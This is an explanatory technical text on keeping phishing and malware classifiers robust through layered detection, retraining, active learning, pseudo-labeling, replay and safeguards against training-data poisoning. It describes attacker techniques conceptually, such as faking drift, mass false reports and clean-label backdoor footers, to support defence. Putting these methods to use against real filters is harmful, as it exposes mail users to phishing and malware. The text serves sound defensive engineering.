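Layered defenses raise the cost of evasion because the attacker has to get past every layer. Suppose the lopsided filter has a second check behind it that looks only at past correspondence, and getting past that check means hijacking a trusted account at a cost of 8. Evasion now costs 4 + 8 = 12, which is more than it is worth to the attacker, although neither check alone would be a deterrent.

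Facebook's spam detection works this way, according to Apruzzese and colleagues. Each of its four layers combines machine learning with other methods. The upper layers stop attacks that depend on volume, including repeated testing, and only a few events reach the deep learning model at the bottom. The response draws on several layers and is delayed, so attackers may not be able to tell what gave them away. One of the researchers worked at Facebook's parent company, so the account is well informed but not independent.

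Adding a second layer of detection helps more when the two layers fail on different items. If 30% of altered messages get past each layer, only 9% get past both when the layers fail independently, but 30% do when the same messages get past each. In *REPLICANT*, malware altered to evade one detector also evaded a second, similar one 59.4% of the time, and 41.3% of the time when the two differed in design, features and training year. That difference is smaller than one would hope. All the detectors examined the apps' code and declarations without running them, so even those with different features relied on much the same evidence.

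An attacker may also bypass the classifier. Evtimov and colleagues found that systems containing a classifier can be attacked by means other than misleading inputs. A mail filter that already has a good model of the text would therefore probably benefit more from a mediocre check on sender history than from another good text model.

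## Retraining without letting attackers steer the model

Even a classifier that is hard to evade needs regular updates, because legitimate mail changes and attackers find new methods. Each update trains on recent mail, some of which attackers wrote, so they can try to influence the next model as well as evade the current one.

### One update cycle

Suppose the operator updates the example filter every week. One cycle goes like this:

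1. The software saves the week's seven million messages, with the features, score and decision for each.
2. Engineers select a few hundred messages for people to label, and decide which of the others to train on.
3. Analysts label the selected messages. Recipients' reports and sandbox results supply more labels.
4. A training run produces a candidate model.
5. Engineers compare the candidate with the current model on the same messages.
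6. The candidate goes to a few customers first and then to the rest.
7. If it does badly, the operator returns to an earlier version.

Attackers can interfere with the first three steps by sending some of the messages, making a message odd enough to be worth labeling, and using accounts they control to report phishing as legitimate. The operator has a chance to notice this interference in the last three steps.

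### Schedules and alarms

Retraining on a fixed schedule beat waiting for a drift alarm in most of Dasari's simulations, but alarms can greatly reduce how often a model is retrained. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tried a detector that draws a boundary around one batch of malware and counts how many samples in the next batch fall outside it. A neural network retrained only when this count changed markedly was 94.9% accurate, close to the 96.7% from retraining on every batch, and needed about 65% fewer retrainings. With MMD as the detector, accuracy was 93.8%, with about 69% fewer retrainings. Again, they chose the settings after seeing the results.

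Attackers can fake drift to trigger an early update. They can also exploit a weekly schedule by sending misleading messages just before the update, because they can predict when it will happen. It seems best to keep the schedule and have drift alarms alert an engineer, who checks what changed before deciding whether to retrain early.

### Training on logged features

A feature's meaning can change even if the mail stays the same. Suppose the filter checks whether a message names a company on a list of often-imitated brands. In January the list has 50 names, and 1,000 of the 10,000 messages that match it are phishing. By December the operator has extended the list to 200 names, and 1,200 of 30,000 matches are phishing. Extending the list has lowered the share of matches that are phishing from 10% to 4%.

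For such features, Shiebler advises training on values logged over a long period, meaning the values the filter computed when each message arrived, and retraining and redeploying as often as possible. In a training set with both versions of the list, a match carries a 5.5% risk. That is a little too high for December, but because the meaning of a match varies in the training data, training will shift some weight to more consistent features.

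Engineers could instead recompute the feature for every old message with the December list. The model would fit that list better but handle the next edit less well. If the newest version matters most, engineers can keep the logged values and give recent messages more weight. They also need to mark periods when a lookup was down, because the logs include the errors from those outages.

### Choosing what to label

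Active learning means choosing a limited number of new items for people to label, then retraining on them. These are usually the items the model is least certain about.

Suppose analysts can label 400 delivered messages a week. About one delivered message in a thousand is phishing, so a random sample of 400 would probably contain none. If the analysts instead label messages that scored between 0.15 and 0.20, just below the threshold, they will find about 70 phishing messages, provided the scores are accurate.

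Alam and colleagues measured the benefit of labeling the apps a classifier is least certain about. They used two collections of Android apps and only 50 labels a month, about 4% of the apps in the newer collection (2019–2021) and 2% in the older one (2012–2018). When the 50 apps were chosen at random, XGBoost's average F1 was 62.5% on the newer apps and 79.2% on the older ones. When they were the apps it was least certain about, its average F1 was 81.3% and 88.7%. XGBoost also beat a neural network designed for active learning, which reached 68.5% and 86.7%.

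But choosing messages by uncertainty misses attacks that the model confidently passes. A phishing message from a hijacked account may score 0.01, and analysts who review only messages near the threshold will never see it. Part of the labeling budget should therefore go to random messages and to messages that recipients report. Attackers can also waste the budget by sending hundreds of harmless messages that score near the threshold, such as at 0.19. Grouping near-copies and labeling one or two from each group makes this less effective.

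### Letting the model label its own data

Analysts can label only a tiny share of seven million messages. Pseudo-labeling adds more labels by treating the model's own confident predictions as correct. This is most attractive when true labels take weeks to arrive.

Alam and colleagues' method, ADAPT, repeats four steps each month:

1. It accepts predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, with separate thresholds for malware and harmless files.
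2. It makes altered copies by swapping in feature values from other items of the same class. It keeps a copy only if the model still gives it the original label.
3. It blends pairs of items, along with their labels. This technique, called mixup, makes the model less overconfident.
4. It retrains the model on the original labeled data and all the new items.

The thresholds follow the model's confidence. If μ is the average confidence this month for predictions of one class, and τ is that class's base threshold, then

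new threshold = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where λ sets how fast the threshold moves. With τ at 70%, μ at 60% and λ at 0.5, the threshold falls to 65%. Without this adjustment, the model would accept fewer and fewer examples of malware as malware drifted away from the training data.

On the older Android apps, the best base thresholds were between 63% and 70% for malware but between 96% and 98% for harmless apps. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware, so even a moderately suspicious app is probably worth learning from as malware. But malware does imitate harmless apps, so a low threshold for harmless apps would add it to the training data as harmless.

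The table gives XGBoost's average F1 on five collections. The last column is for a model retrained with every true label but without the altered and blended items.

| | Never updated | ADAPT | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android apps, 2019–2021 | 44.9% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android apps, 2012–2018 | 66.5% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
| Windows files, 2019–2020 | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows files, 2018 | 92.3% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
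| PDF files, 2012 | 97.9% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

On the newer Android apps, ADAPT achieved about half the improvement that true labels would have given, without using any new labels, but it still missed 57% of the malware. On the older apps, it cut the share of missed malware from 43% to 22%, but the false positive rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, which would be too high for most mail filters.

(The 68.3% for true labels is lower than the 81.3% that XGBoost reached with 50 well-chosen labels a month. That is surprising. Alam and colleagues tuned the models separately for the two tests, so it is safer not to compare figures across them.)

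### How confident errors reinforce themselves

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 messages with a certain combination of features, and 20 of them are phishing. The model learns a risk of 2%. Attackers then adopt the combination, and next month 1,000 of the 5,000 messages that have it are phishing. The true risk is now 20%, but the model is still 98% confident that each message is legitimate, so it labels all 5,000 that way. When these labels are added to the training data, only 20 of the 6,000 messages with the combination are marked as phishing. The retrained model therefore estimates the risk at 0.33%, a sixth of its earlier estimate, although the true risk has risen tenfold.

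A few true labels won't fix this by themselves. If analysts check 50 of the 5,000 messages and find that 10 are phishing, the estimate rises only to 0.5%, because the other 4,950 pseudo-labels outweigh them. Engineers have to give human labels more weight, or discard the pseudo-labels of similar messages once people find errors among them.

Researchers call this self-poisoning, and it can be severe. DroidEvolver, an early Android detector that updated itself this way, did well in its original tests but deteriorated suddenly when other researchers retested it with a realistic share of malware. In Alam and colleagues' comparison, another self-training method ended up flagging 92% of harmless Windows files from 2018 as malware. ADAPT was much more stable, though on the older Android apps it increasingly labeled harmless apps as malware, especially after four years.

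Pseudo-labels also add little once good labels are available. When Alam and colleagues combined ADAPT with 50 chosen labels a month, F1 rose by only 0.4 points on the newer Android apps and 0.7 on the older ones. It seems sensible to use pseudo-labels as a stopgap and replace them as true labels come in.

### Old attacks that return

A model trained only on recent data can lose the ability to recognize older attacks, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Attackers could then bring back old malware, perhaps slightly modified. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) calls this a retrograde malware attack.

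Recent data can omit many known malware families. Of the 913 families in one collection of Windows files from January 2018, only 551 appeared again in February. A model updated on February's files alone would get no new examples of the other 362.

The obvious remedy is to retrain on everything, but the data keep growing. Replay instead adds a limited number of old samples to each update. MADAR, the method that Rahman and colleagues developed, chooses them by family. If the budget has room for β malware samples, a family gets

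β × (samples in the family) / (all malware samples).

A family with 5% of the malware gets 50 out of 1,000 places. Half of those go to typical members and half to unusual ones, because malware families tend to form several scattered clusters. MADAR finds the unusual members with an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates outliers from the rest of the data.

Rahman and colleagues updated neural networks monthly on Windows files from 2018 and yearly on Android apps from 2008 to 2016. After each update, they tested the model on samples from every period up to that point. The table gives the average accuracy.

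| Old samples in each update | Windows, chosen at random | Windows, MADAR | Android, chosen at random | Android, MADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1% | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 1,000 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 95.3% | 95.8% |
| 10,000 | 94.1% | 94.7% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 200,000 | 95.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 97.0% |
| All | 96.4% | 96.4% | 97.3% | 97.3% |

The differences in accuracy look small partly because about 90% of the Android apps were harmless. If every error were a missed malicious app, 94.4% accuracy would mean missing more than half the malware, and 97.3% would mean missing about a quarter.

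Careful selection helped most with small budgets, and with 200,000 samples a random choice did about as well. Careful selection made more difference when the model had to name the family of each Windows sample. With 1,000 old samples, a version of MADAR that gives every family an equal share reached 79.4% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for random choice. Two standard replay methods from image recognition scored about 70% on the Windows detection task with large budgets, far worse than no replay.

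For most operators, a large random sample of old data is probably good enough. MADAR needs malware family names, which many samples lack. It also picks from all earlier samples, so it saves training time more than storage. These tests measured forgetting and don't show how often attackers bring back old malware.

### Keeping a hardened model hardened

Adversarial training makes a detector harder to evade, but later updates on ordinary data may undo this effect.

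McFadden and colleagues tested this with the seven Android detectors in *REPLICANT*, comparing five ways of maintaining a detector over three years. The methods that used active learning got labels for 400 uncertain apps a month. The table gives F1 and the share of altered malware that got through, both averaged over time. A white-box attacker has full access to the detector, while a black-box attacker learns only whether it blocked each attempt.

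| | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7% | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Active learning | 49.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training, then no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then active learning | 47.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Combined method | 49.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Active learning nearly doubled F1 but did almost nothing against altered malware. Adversarial training worked well against altered malware but did little for F1. Applying one after the other gave most of both benefits, but about a fifth of the altered malware got through again. The model may have forgotten how to detect it, since the monthly updates contained no altered malware.

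Each month, the combined method trains a new simulated attacker against the current detector, using the malware collected that month. It then adds the altered malware that evaded the detector to the newly labeled apps and retrains on both. This lowered F1 by less than a point compared with active learning alone and kept nearly all the resistance to evasion.

However, the attackers in this comparison kept using strategies learned at the start, while the defenders updated every month. The earlier tests of hardening showed that an attacker does better when it can learn against the hardened detectors, especially with modifications that were missing from the training. The 0.6% is therefore good evidence that updates need not destroy a defense, but it is not a reliable estimate of what an attacker that kept adapting would achieve.

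An F1 of 49% is also still low. If four out of five alarms were correct, a detector with that score would catch only about 35% of malware. Alam and colleagues got much higher scores from far fewer labels on other Android collections, so an operator can't expect either study's labeling budget to produce the same result elsewhere.

### Poisoning through the update cycle

The simplest way to poison a filter is to use many accounts to report phishing as legitimate. With pseudo-labeling, the attacker doesn't even need to file false reports, because any phishing message that the filter confidently passes becomes a training example of legitimate mail. Alam and colleagues leave defense against deliberate poisoning to future work.

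Careful labeling doesn't stop every poisoning attack. An attacker could send many harmless newsletters with an unusual footer, which analysts would correctly label legitimate. The retrained filter may then treat the footer as a sign of safety and rate phishing messages that contain it as less suspicious. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning, and the footer is a backdoor. The filter's results on ordinary mail barely change.

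Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this kind of attack on a neural network that classifies malware. They assumed that people had labeled every added file correctly. The added files were harmless but carried the attacker's pattern, and they tested whether malware with the same pattern got past the network. The table gives ranges because they built the patterns with three different substitute models. It also includes results for the same patterns without poisoning.

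| | Passed by the normal model | Passed by the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Windows files, small changes | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| Windows files, largest changes | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| Android apps, up to 50 features changed | 71–72% | 87–88% |
| Android apps, up to 500 features changed | 95–99% | 99.6–100% |

Most of the malware behind the high success rates in the last column would have evaded the model even without poisoning. Poisoning made a clear difference mainly for Android apps with few changes, cutting the share that the model caught from about 28% to 13%. It might matter more against a classifier that is harder to evade to begin with, but this study didn't test one.

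An attacker may not need many files. In the test with the largest changes to Windows files, 100 poisoned files, equal to less than half a percent of the original training set, worked nearly as well as 1,000.

Adding more poisoned files sometimes made the attack less successful when malware also had to get past a drift detector. This happened with CADE, and with Transcendent when it used the same kind of network as CADE. That network is trained to rebuild each file from a compressed form. As it trained on more files with the pattern, it learned to place them apart from ordinary harmless files. Malware with the pattern then looked unusual, and the detector sent it to an analyst. An operator can't count on this effect because it depends on the detector's design.

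The experiment favored the attacker in one respect, because every file added during retraining was poisoned. In a real update, most new files would come from other people.

### Safeguards for the training data

The case for the safeguards below is based on reasoning about the example filter. The numbers are illustrative and don't measure how well any safeguard would work against a real attacker.

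**Limits on one source.** Suppose 200 training messages contain a certain phrase and 20 of them are phishing, so the estimated risk is 10%. An attacker who adds 1,000 harmless messages with the phrase lowers the estimate to 1.7%. If the operator uses at most ten messages from each domain, an attacker with five domains can add only 50, and the estimate stays at 8%. The limit reduces accuracy only slightly, because the model learns almost nothing from the thousandth copy of a shop's newsletter. But an attacker with 100 domains, which cost a few hundred dollars, can still add all 1,000 messages. A stricter rule would take examples of legitimate mail mainly from senders to whom recipients have replied.

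**Delayed use of suspicious data.** The operator could wait two weeks before training on mail from new senders that passed as legitimate, to give recipients time to report phishing. If recipients report one in five phishing messages, a campaign of 50 messages will almost certainly produce a report, while a campaign of three will do so only about half the time. One report is enough only if the software can use it to find the campaign's other messages. Confirmed phishing can go into training at once, since delaying it would mostly help attackers. The delay does nothing against clean-label poisoning, which uses harmless messages, such as newsletters, that recipients have no reason to report.

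A **trusted hold-out set** is a collection of test messages that attackers had little chance to influence and whose labels analysts have checked. Testing a retrained model on it reveals broad damage. Suppose the current model catches 900 of 1,000 phishing messages in the set and the retrained candidate catches 870. The candidate catches 30 that the current model misses, and misses 60 that the current model catches. If the two were equally good, these counts would typically differ by about nine or ten by chance, so a difference of 30 is strong evidence that the candidate is worse. The 60 newly missed messages are worth examining closely, especially if they have something in common. A hold-out set will not reveal a backdoor unless some of its phishing messages contain the attacker's pattern. It also becomes outdated, so engineers need a test on recent mail as well.

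Rahman and colleagues test on every past period, which is worth copying, but engineers should check each result separately. If they test the filter on 50 old campaigns and recall on one of them falls from 95% to 20%, the average falls by only 1.5 points. An operator who sees only the average would probably release the model.

Replay, which protects against forgetting, can make poisoning last longer. A poisoned message that gets into the store of old samples may come back in every later update. The store therefore needs the same limits and checks as new data.

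### Comparing, releasing and rolling back

Engineers have to compare the candidate and the current model at the same false positive rate. Suppose the candidate catches 92% of phishing instead of 90%, but wrongly flags 1.5% of legitimate mail instead of 1%. It catches 200 more phishing messages a day but raises 4,950 more false alarms. If engineers adjust its threshold so that it also flags 1% of legitimate mail, the candidate may prove better than the current model or show no advantage. Retraining can change the scale of the scores, so the old threshold of 0.20 is rarely still right.

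The next step is to run the candidate on live mail without letting it make decisions. The most informative messages are those the current model flags and the candidate would pass. If there are 3,000 a day, analysts can check 100 and look for a shared sender, link or phrase.

This trial may miss a backdoor, because a patient attacker will wait to use it until the new model is in service. It helps to keep the old model running in the background for several weeks after the release. When the attacker starts using the backdoor, the two models will start to disagree about one kind of message. A staged release also limits how many customers the first attacks reach, although it can't expose a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

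Rolling back a retrained model is harder than rolling back a faulty configuration file. Suppose poisoned messages arrived in the first week of March, and engineers discover them at the end of the month. With weekly updates, four versions of the model have trained on those messages, so the previous version is affected too. The operator has to return to the last version from February, which was not trained on March's attacks. Until a clean replacement is ready, hand-written rules can block messages with the attacker's pattern and cover the most serious new campaigns.

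To do this, the operator must have kept each version of the model with its threshold, the code that computed its features, and a list of its training data. Without the list, nobody can tell which versions are affected. Engineers also have to remove the poisoned messages from the training data and the store of old samples, and discard any pseudo-labels that the affected models produced. If they only restore the old model, the next scheduled update will train on the poisoned data again.
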